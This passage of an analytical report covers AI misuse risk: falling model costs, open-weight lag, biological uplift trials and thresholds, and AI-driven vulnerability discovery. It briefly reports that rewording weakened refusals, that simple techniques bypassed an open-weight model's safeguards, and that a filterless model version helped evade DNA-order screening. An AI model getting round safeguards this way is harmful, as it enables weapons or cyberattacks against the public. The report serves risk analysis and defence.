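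*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found a steeper fall of 13-fold a year, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the fall at about 47% a quarter since 2023. In Roodman and Bye's main example, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop. This drop was unusually fast, at about 80-fold a year. At the average rate, the price would have dropped about 47-fold in 18 months.

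Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye found that they initially fell 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it. *The Price of Progress* reports a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. If the price falls by a factor of *k* each year, a task that costs $1,000 will cost $10 after log(100)/log(*k*) years.

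| Yearly fall | Where the figure comes from | Time for the cost to drop from $1,000 to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | *The Price of Progress*, lowest-scoring models | 8.7 years |
| 5-fold | *The Price of Progress*, low end of the main estimate | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | *The Price of Progress*, high end of the main estimate | 2.0 years |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 1.8 years |
| 31-fold | *The Price of Progress*, highest-scoring models | 1.3 years |

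The main estimates therefore disagree less than they seem to, since they all imply that the cost falls a hundredfold within two or three years. The 1.7-fold rate applies to abilities that were already old and cheap, unlike a newly dangerous capability.

AISI's costs are closer to the price of an attack. A run on its simulated network, with 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did not perform as well, getting less far than a closed model seven months older. The short tasks that both models in a pair always solved allow a fairer comparison. On these, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. In a similar comparison, GLM-5.2 was only 2.5 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6, at $6.12 against $15.17. These figures use the developers'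 advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

Real work also costs more than answering test questions, because it includes failed attempts and checking. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. That is millions of times the price of answering a science question, but an ordinary criminal could easily afford it.

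### The cost of training a model

Training costs have fallen more slowly. *AI* (2026), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that better algorithms double the effective computing power available for training about every eight months, and better chips double it about every two years. Together that is about two doublings a year, so the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability should fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.6 million three years later, still far too much for most individuals.

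The drop in training compute can look much larger in single cases. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4 (July 2025) took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than seven months later, scored slightly higher and took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about 86 times fewer. But Epoch AI labels its Grok 4 estimate speculative, and Grok 4 seems to have been inefficient for its time, since GPT-5 came out a month later, scored higher and used about an eighth of the compute.

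### Whether cheap models will catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that models with small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. It compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. The second developer pulls ahead at first, but each further increase in computing improves its model by less. Better chips and algorithms meanwhile help both developers, so the gap eventually narrows.

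The argument uses a standard result about loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The part of the loss that training can remove follows the formula

loss = *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

where *C* is effective computing power and *A* and α are constants, with α between 0 and 1. As *C* grows, both developers' losses approach zero, and so does the difference between them.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares the original authors, shows that this conclusion depends on what one measures. Suppose that a single error ruins a task of many steps and that both developers' models start with a 10% chance of error at each step. Effective computing grows fourfold a year for the cheap model, as calculated above, and 14.4-fold for the leader, whose spending also grows. According to the paper, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times more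 computing. If *e* is the chance of error at each step, the longest task that a model completes half the time has log(0.5)/log(1 − *e*) steps.

| Years | Cheap model's error rate | Leader's error rate | Difference in percentage points | Cheap model's longest task | Leader's longest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 3 | 5.3% | 2.9% | 2.4 | 13 steps | 23 steps |
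| 10 | 1.2% | 0.16% | 1.0 | 58 steps | 420 steps |
| 20 | 0.14% | 0.003% | 0.14 | 500 steps | 26,000 steps |

The difference between the two models' error rates peaks after about three years and then shrinks towards zero. Over the same period, the leader's advantage in task length grows from less than twofold to about fiftyfold. After 20 years, the two models perform about equally well on a 50-step task, but only the leader's model is usable for a 10,000-step task.

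Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap must eventually close on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score. On a measure without a maximum, it closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can now defeat the world champion, so more computing power doesn't help with that, but it can still help one chess program beat another.

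The case for a lasting lead rests on these open-ended abilities and on rapidly rising investment. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running frontier models on its tests rises 3- to 18-fold a year because the models are larger and reason at greater length. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond accompanied this higher spending, so an attacker with a fixed budget would have seen much slower progress than the headlines suggested.

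Keeping the best algorithms secret would also help the leaders, but Fogelson and colleagues argue that if some progress is still shared, secrecy only delays convergence. The original argument assumes training on a fixed body of data, so it may also fail for models that learn from material they generate themselves. And the leaders can keep multiplying their spending only if their revenue grows fast enough to pay for it.

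The short lags of open-weight models don't give either side much support. Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon, which make the models in the table of lags, are not limited to fixed budgets of $1,000. Their success shows that a well-funded follower can stay within months of the frontier, not that an individual can train an equally good model at home. For misuse, this distinction often doesn't matter, because the follower can publish its model.

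### What the figures mean for each kind of threshold

Fogelson and colleagues apply their argument to fixed danger levels, such as the ability to guide a novice through key steps in making a weapon. The argument implies that many developers with small budgets may eventually be able to build a model that does this reliably.

The measurements suggest that an open-weight model might reach the dangerous level roughly two to ten months after the frontier does, and a model that runs on a gaming computer within about a year. The price of running the capability might fall a hundredfold within two or three years. In the earlier example, where the frontier reaches a danger level of 181 in May 2027, an open-weight model would reach it between July 2027 and March 2028. Planners should give more weight to the early date than to the average, because a single release is enough to make the capability widely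 available. The later dates would be more realistic if benchmark scores exaggerate how well cheaper models perform dangerous tasks.

On a relative view, the size of the lag behind the frontier matters more than the falling price, and the lag has no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and the two late-2026 models in the table were 64 and 175 days behind at theirs. This fits the prediction that risk stays roughly level over the years, but risk could still vary a lot from month to month. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a lag of 64 days is about 2.5 points and a lag of 93 days is about 3.6. Under the hypothetical rule that a model is dangerous within three points of the frontier, an unchanged Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been dangerous at release and safe a month later.

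Some parts of an attack have no natural maximum, including its speed, the number of targets and the ability to adapt to active defenders. A growing lead in these areas would help defenders, provided they have the better models. But low prices can make up for some of an attacker's disadvantage. A budget of $10,000 buys about 120 runs on AISI's simulated network at $85 each, or about 8,400 at $1.19. A weaker model that usually fails might still succeed once in 8,400 attempts, unless its failures alert the defenders. AISI's tests cannot measure how much protection such alerts would give, because its networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

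## Whether biology has a fixed danger level, and whether models have reached it

Falling prices matter only once a model can give dangerous help, and biology is the usual example of a field where help becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability. Developers have set biological thresholds in their safety policies and treat some of their models as having reached them. The evidence from trials with people is less clear, because a model can outscore virologists on a test and still make little difference to a novice in a laboratory.

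### How developers define the thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. CB-1 covers weapons that somebody has already developed, while CB-2 covers new ones, which are mainly a concern when people already have expert help.

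OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It rates a model High if the model gives novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It rates a model Critical if the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work itself with the right equipment. For the High rating, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

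These definitions depend on words like "significantly" and "meaningful", which two careful assessors could interpret differently. A developer can also move a threshold by editing its wording, even if the threshold doesn't depend on other models. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that in 2026 Anthropic changed CB-2 from help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to the ability to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that greatly speeds up a competent team without being able to replace a world-leading specialist would seem to meet only the old definition.

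### Where the leading models stand

Anthropic first acted on the lower threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included measures to stop the model from helping with certain weapons-development tasks. Anthropic called the decision precautionary because it could not rule out the danger.

Anthropic's later judgements were firmer. It concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had probably crossed CB-1, the lower threshold. *CB Threat Models* notes that the model could save even experts substantial time. In September Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold too, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

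That last judgement is getting harder to make. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it cannot give the same assurance about today's models. It therefore launched Claude Fable 5 with stronger safeguards, which restrict a wide range of biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses.

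OpenAI said in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High level in biology, and a month later it treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached it. In September 2026 it rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra was the first model it had rated Critical, so none of its models had received that rating in biology by then.

Developers often treat a model as having reached a threshold when they can't show that it hasn't. This is a sensible rule for deciding on safeguards, but it makes the date they are introduced a poor guide to when models become dangerous.

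### Scores above those of experts

The case that models have become dangerous rests partly on their test scores. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, some with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. Experts score about 22%, even with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any resource except AI and colleagues.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. The model scored 52.0% on one test, higher than every expert who had taken it. It also beat the experts on tests of molecular biology and of work with especially worrying pathogens. On a fourth test, which covered knowledge that only a few specialists have, one expert did better than the model but had answered just two questions.

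SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct step change in biological capability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the virology test, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. It also did slightly better on the pathogen test but worse on the other two tests.

SecureBio tested versions without some or all of the usual safeguards, and the scores for GPT-6.2 Astra exclude the questions it refused. Safeguards can fail in unexpected places. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its separate biological filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, though the versions with full safeguards refused them throughout. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all such requests.

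Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours talking with GPT-5.5. It tended to discuss concepts while withholding practical details, though rewording a request sometimes weakened its refusals. In one conversation it proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a study that hadn't been published yet. SecureBio thought the model's caution probably limited its uplift for novices, but that the model might still help experienced people choose a research direction and identify the main obstacles. The limit for novices therefore came from the model's refusals rather than a lack of knowledge, and it would disappear in an equally capable open-weight model retrained to stop refusing.

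### Two trials with novices

The largest public laboratory trial found much less uplift than the test scores might suggest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet and AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, run without safety filters.

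The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but even the largest difference, in growing cells, narrowly missed statistical significance (68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in growing cells was significant, at 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it.

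Other results suggest some benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the results in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of completing the core tasks by about 1.3, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, this range implies a success rate with AI of about 5% to 15%. The pooled analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers designed it after seeing how few people had finished.

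The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Its planners had expected 18.8% to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. With success as rare as it turned out to be, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

A second study, which used computer-based tasks, found that access to AI had a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people who could program did the computing tasks, and most of these people did only one.

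AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%. The headline figure of a 4.16-fold improvement slightly overstates this change because it is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

AI did not help on one set of tasks, where the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Participants without AI scored slightly higher than those with it (58.2% against 53.4%). This suggests that much of the uplift on other tasks came from AI's help with finding and sorting information.

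Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, but their conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use goes too far. Most of the tasks were test questions, which there is less reason to refuse than an open request for a weapon, and participants who did not mention a difficulty may still have had one.

### Why the results diverge

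Both studies used models from about the same period, so better AI does not explain the difference. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain it. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core laboratory tasks by 4.16, about 23% of the AI group (17 or 18 people) would have finished. Only four did, and 23% is outside the trial's margin of error.

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. A novice can copy a model's answer onto a test, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the procedure, notice when it fails and work out why. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video is better for learning physical skills. The laboratory trial also counted participants as successful only if they completed all three core tasks, while the computer study gave credit for each correct answer.

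Novices also use AI badly. In the computer study, the models often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology test, they scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them scored 25.3%. Experts who already know what matters write the test questions, but a novice may not know what to ask or which answer to believe. In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

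It is less clear whether practice would solve this. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell during the eight weeks. But 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, an obvious way to get advice, so people with more training in using the models might have done better.

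The laboratory trial can also overstate or understate the danger. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set anything up, so the tasks were easier to finish than a real project would be. But the models are now more than a year old, and later ones may give more reliable advice or control laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

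### A statistical test for uplift

If "significant help" is too vague, a developer could define it numerically before testing a model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, propose such a definition. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Participants write attack plans with or without a model, and experts who don't know which plans had AI help score them on measures such as accuracy and likelihood of success. The uplift is "material" if at least one measure passes all of these tests:

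- The difference between plans with and without the model is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons.
- The difference is at least 10% of the measure's range, such as ten points on a scale from 0 to 100.
- Both of these hold when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to improve a plan they have already written.

The framework sets further conditions for a developer to conclude that a model gives dangerous uplift. For example, experts must judge that at least 10% of the model-assisted plans they assess contain instruction as good as an expert's, and the estimated chance of success must exceed a level based on past attempts at real attacks.

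Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tried the method on an unreleased model with 527 participants. Participants in the biological part had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. The model gave expert-level instruction in 19% of the biological plans, 26% of the nuclear ones, 68% of the radiological ones and 69% of the chemical ones. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then added safeguards in that area, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a new test.

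Experts rated the chemical instruction at their own level in more than two thirds of cases, but the plans did not improve enough to count as uplift. A high score for expertise is therefore weak evidence of uplift, which is consistent with the difference between SecureBio's results and those of the laboratory trial.

Fixing the rule in advance stops a developer from choosing a convenient standard after seeing the results. But this rule makes uplift hard to find because it requires the model to help with both new plans and revised ones. In at least one area, the model significantly improved one kind of plan and significantly worsened the other. An attacker could use the model in whichever way worked better.

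The ten-point requirement is also badly suited to rare events. A model that raised the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 9% would make the risk nine times higher, but the eight-point rise would not count. In the biological part of the study, the lowest of the experts' average estimates for the chance of mass casualties was 2.6%. An estimate that low could not have been ten points higher than the estimate for plans made without the model, even if the latter had been zero. Other measures, such as accuracy, could still have met the requirement.

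Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' estimates of success are informed guesses. Gupta and colleagues also expect to recalibrate the numerical thresholds as models improve. If the thresholds rose along with model capabilities, the test would become more like a relative one.

### Why there is no single line

An attack has several stages, and a model may help a lot with one and hardly at all with another. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances of completing each stage. The table gives an invented example for a novice and a trained biologist.

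| | Novice alone | Novice with a model | Biologist alone | Biologist with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Laboratory work | 5% | 7% | 60% | 70% |
| Everything else | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Whole attack | 0.05% | 0.7% | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Expected successes if 1,000 novices or 50 biologists try | 0.5 | 7 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

The model makes the novice 14 times more likely to succeed and the biologist 2.3 times more likely, but the novice's chance rises by less than one percentage point and the biologist's by more than six. The model would therefore count as dangerous only when used by novices if the threshold were "ten times more likely," and only when used by biologists if it were "five points more likely." Which group contributes more to total risk also depends on how many people in each would try, which nobody knows.

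The hardest remaining stage limits how much improvement at the other stages can help. If the model's help with planning became perfect, the novice's overall chance of success would only double, from 0.7% to 1.4%. If instead the novice's chance of completing the laboratory work rose from 7% to 70%, the overall chance would rise tenfold. This may be why virology scores can keep climbing while what novices can do changes little.

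Biology itself could contain several such obstacles. A model that removes one may then add little until the next is removed too. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that a general AI model combined with a specialised biological one may have capabilities that neither shows when tested alone. A threshold for single models could miss these.

But uplift can rise steeply without a sudden jump. Suppose an attack has ten equally difficult stages and a model raises the attacker's chance of completing each one. At 50% per stage, the whole attack succeeds 0.1% of the time. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Most of the increase in danger then happens within a limited range of capability, and a fixed threshold near the start of that range would be a useful approximation.

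These results are therefore consistent with a weaker form of the absolute view. They don't show that the danger depends on how far a model is from the frontier. But the danger increases over a range of capability that differs between actors and weapons, so a developer who sets a single threshold within that range is also deciding how much risk to accept.

Most of the evidence concerns novices. One of the few trials to test experts is the one Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs planned a response to a catastrophic biological scenario from an attacker's point of view. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, but none of the plans was fully workable. No public laboratory trial appears to have tested experienced biologists, who have fewer obstacles left.

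### Who asks for help

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The users were all working scientists, several of them in programmes with state support. Anthropic withheld their names and countries. It did not claim that they intended harm, so the New York Times headline "Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons" suggests a more definite purpose than Anthropic had established.

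In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research by a military institute. The research would have altered a virus in ways that could make it spread more easily. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and began using other companies' more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse.

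In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used only its weakest models. Anthropic estimated that these models gave mainly clerical help, such as data analysis and support with study design.

The filters let through most of the work in the other three cases. Anthropic had built them mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, but the scientists in two of these cases were designing new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. The third scientist was preparing research meant to weaken a virus, and that research could also show how to preserve the virus's harmful features. Blocking all such work would also block useful medical research, so Anthropic now favours giving the strongest biological capabilities only to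 users whose identity and purpose it can check.

These cases suggest that the higher threshold, for experts and new weapons, deserves at least as much attention as the lower one. But the cases are weak evidence about how many people want to cause harm. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also chose its five cases because they were notable, so they probably would not include a novice who openly asked for a weapon and was refused, or anyone who used an open-weight model on a private computer.

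### Whether open-weight models have reached the level

An open-weight model has probably passed the capability level at which Anthropic first added its ASL-3 safeguards, which it did for Claude Opus 4. The best direct evidence is the SaferAI evaluation that put the open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. By then, Claude Opus 4 was over a year old and well behind both of those closed models.

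SecureBio's comparisons suggest that open-weight models' lag behind the best model may matter little here. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored higher on the virology test than any other model SecureBio had tested, including the open-weight ones, but an open-weight model could score 20 points lower and still beat most virologists. OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss had roughly equalled o3 on SecureBio's tests in 2025, and o3 had already outscored 94% of the virologists who took the virology test.

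It is less certain that an open-weight model has reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought had probably crossed CB-1. Amazon Ergo has matched Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with stronger biological safeguards, on an index of general ability. But general ability only roughly predicts ability in biology, and public tests tend to overstate what open-weight models can do.

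Training a model on another model's answers may also pass on biological capabilities. Anthropic says companies in China have secretly trained their models on millions of Claude's answers. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the answers contained little about those subjects, but it did not acquire Claude's safeguards.

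An open-weight model is not necessarily dangerous, even if it has reached a capability level that led another developer to add safeguards. Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the laboratory trial, where AI without safety filters gave novices at most a modest advantage. Releasing equally capable open-weight models has therefore probably increased the risk from novices by less than the ASL-3 decision might suggest. It is unclear whether the same is true of models as capable as those of late 2026, because there appears to be no comparable public trial of them.

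## Whether defences can be ready before the capability spreads

Toner's adaptation buffer is the time people have to prepare for a dangerous capability before it spreads. It starts once they know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, usually because a frontier model can already do it or nearly can, and ends when the capability is widely available. Good preparation raises the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous, but it does so in time only if it is finished before the buffer ends.

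Suppose open-weight models are five months behind the frontier and a defence takes nine months to put in place. If work starts on the day the frontier model appears, anyone can use the capability for four months before the defence is ready. If open-weight models lag by *L* months, and preparation takes *P* months and starts *S* months after the capability first appears at the frontier, the dangerous period lasts *S* + *P* − *L* months. If the result is zero or less, the defence is ready in time.

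Toner suggests two ways to gain time. Developers can increase *L* by keeping their newest models private for a while, and better forecasting can reduce *S*, which is negative if people start preparing before the capability exists. In the example, a four-month delay or a four-month head start would be enough. For AI that helps novices make known pathogens, Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of giving such help.

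### What people can prepare

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. The definition excludes measures that change the models or limit who can use them, such as safeguards and export controls. The distinction is similar to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and adjusting to a warmer climate.

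Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a chain of events. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation can reduce any of the last three. The infrastructure examples below are theirs, and the pathogen examples are mostly Toner's, sorted into the same stages.

| Kind of adaptation | What it reduces | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Engineered pathogen |
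|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Attempts | Agreements to bring attackers to justice across borders | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defence | The chance that an attempt causes initial harm | AI-based cyber defence, networks for sharing information | A universal flu vaccine that people have already received |
| Remedy | The damage that follows | Spare systems, plans for rapid repair | Disease surveillance, protective equipment, rapid vaccine production |

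Expected damage is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the average damage of a success. Three mediocre measures that each halve one of these numbers would therefore cut expected damage to an eighth. That would offset an eightfold rise in the number of attackers, which is the main danger on the absolute view.

Bernardi and colleagues also expect that rules aimed at an absolute level of capability will cover more and more small developers, and perhaps eventually individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Rules aimed at relative performance might stay workable for longer, but only if combined with adaptation.

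### When the buffer is too short

Toner acknowledges that adaptation may not work. The companies that run critical infrastructure may find it extremely hard to overhaul their security. If a new technique suddenly improved the hacking skills of existing models, *L* would be zero and there would be no buffer. Toner is most pessimistic about a scenario where several new kinds of misuse appear within a few years, alongside economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil.

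One reason for that pessimism is that preparations overlap when new dangers appear faster than people can prepare for each one. If a new danger appears every *k* months and preparing for each takes *P* months, people have to work on *P*/*k* preparations at once. For example, if each preparation takes two years, people have to work on one at a time when a new danger appears every two years, but four when one appears every six months. Those four compete for the same experts and money.

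### A head start for defenders of software

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they would have a head start on attackers. The model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. According to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the defenders in this programme, called Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. The head start lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, offered strong capabilities of the same kind. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

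Large companies seem to have used the time well. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Companies usually disclose a flaw in their own product when they have a fix for it, so most of these disclosures probably came with fixes. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume.

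Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find there. In early November it listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to a count by the security firm VulnCheck cited in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure.

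That comparison is unfair to Anthropic because most of the 37,966 are candidates that no person has checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the number reviewed as 6,376. Maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about, so the better measure is the share of reported flaws that they had fixed, about 4%.

Even 4% is probably too low. VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which Anthropic updates only occasionally. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. By the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed fixes among 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. Some of that increase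 may reflect better record-keeping rather than faster repair. But about seven in eight reported flaws still had no confirmed fix more than two months after attackers could download GLM-5.3.

The delay comes from the human work of checking and fixing flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months but had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand. Its new service, OSS Scanner, therefore sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them, which leaves the checking to them. Of the first 34 published reports about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had nine still to assess, according to VulnCheck. The experts in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access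 to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also consider the bottleneck to be fixing flaws rather than finding them.

An unfixed flaw is also less likely to stay secret than it used to be. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while reports are still pending. This overlap supports the relative view, but users remain exposed until maintainers fix the flaws.

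Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before the company publishes a serious flaw, starting in January 2027, and 45 days for less serious flaws. The old period assumed that a second person was unlikely to find the same flaw soon, and Anthropic no longer believes this. It makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure, because 30 or 45 days may not be enough. Failures in these systems could also do the most damage.

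### The race to install a repair

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* reports that researchers auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws, and that PHP's developers published emergency fixes on October 21, 2026. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no known mass exploitation.

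Publishing a repair starts a second race, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Suppose a million sites use the faulty software and half of those still exposed install the repair every two days. After ten days, about 31,000 sites, or 3%, remain open to attack. That may still be enough for an attacker who needed the ten days to build a working attack.

The PHP case mostly supports the relative view, since defenders using some of the best models found the flaws first. But the outcome also depended on operators, who updated their software within days or restricted their sites until they had. This is the kind of preparation that Toner wants to spread.

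### The attacks of late 2026

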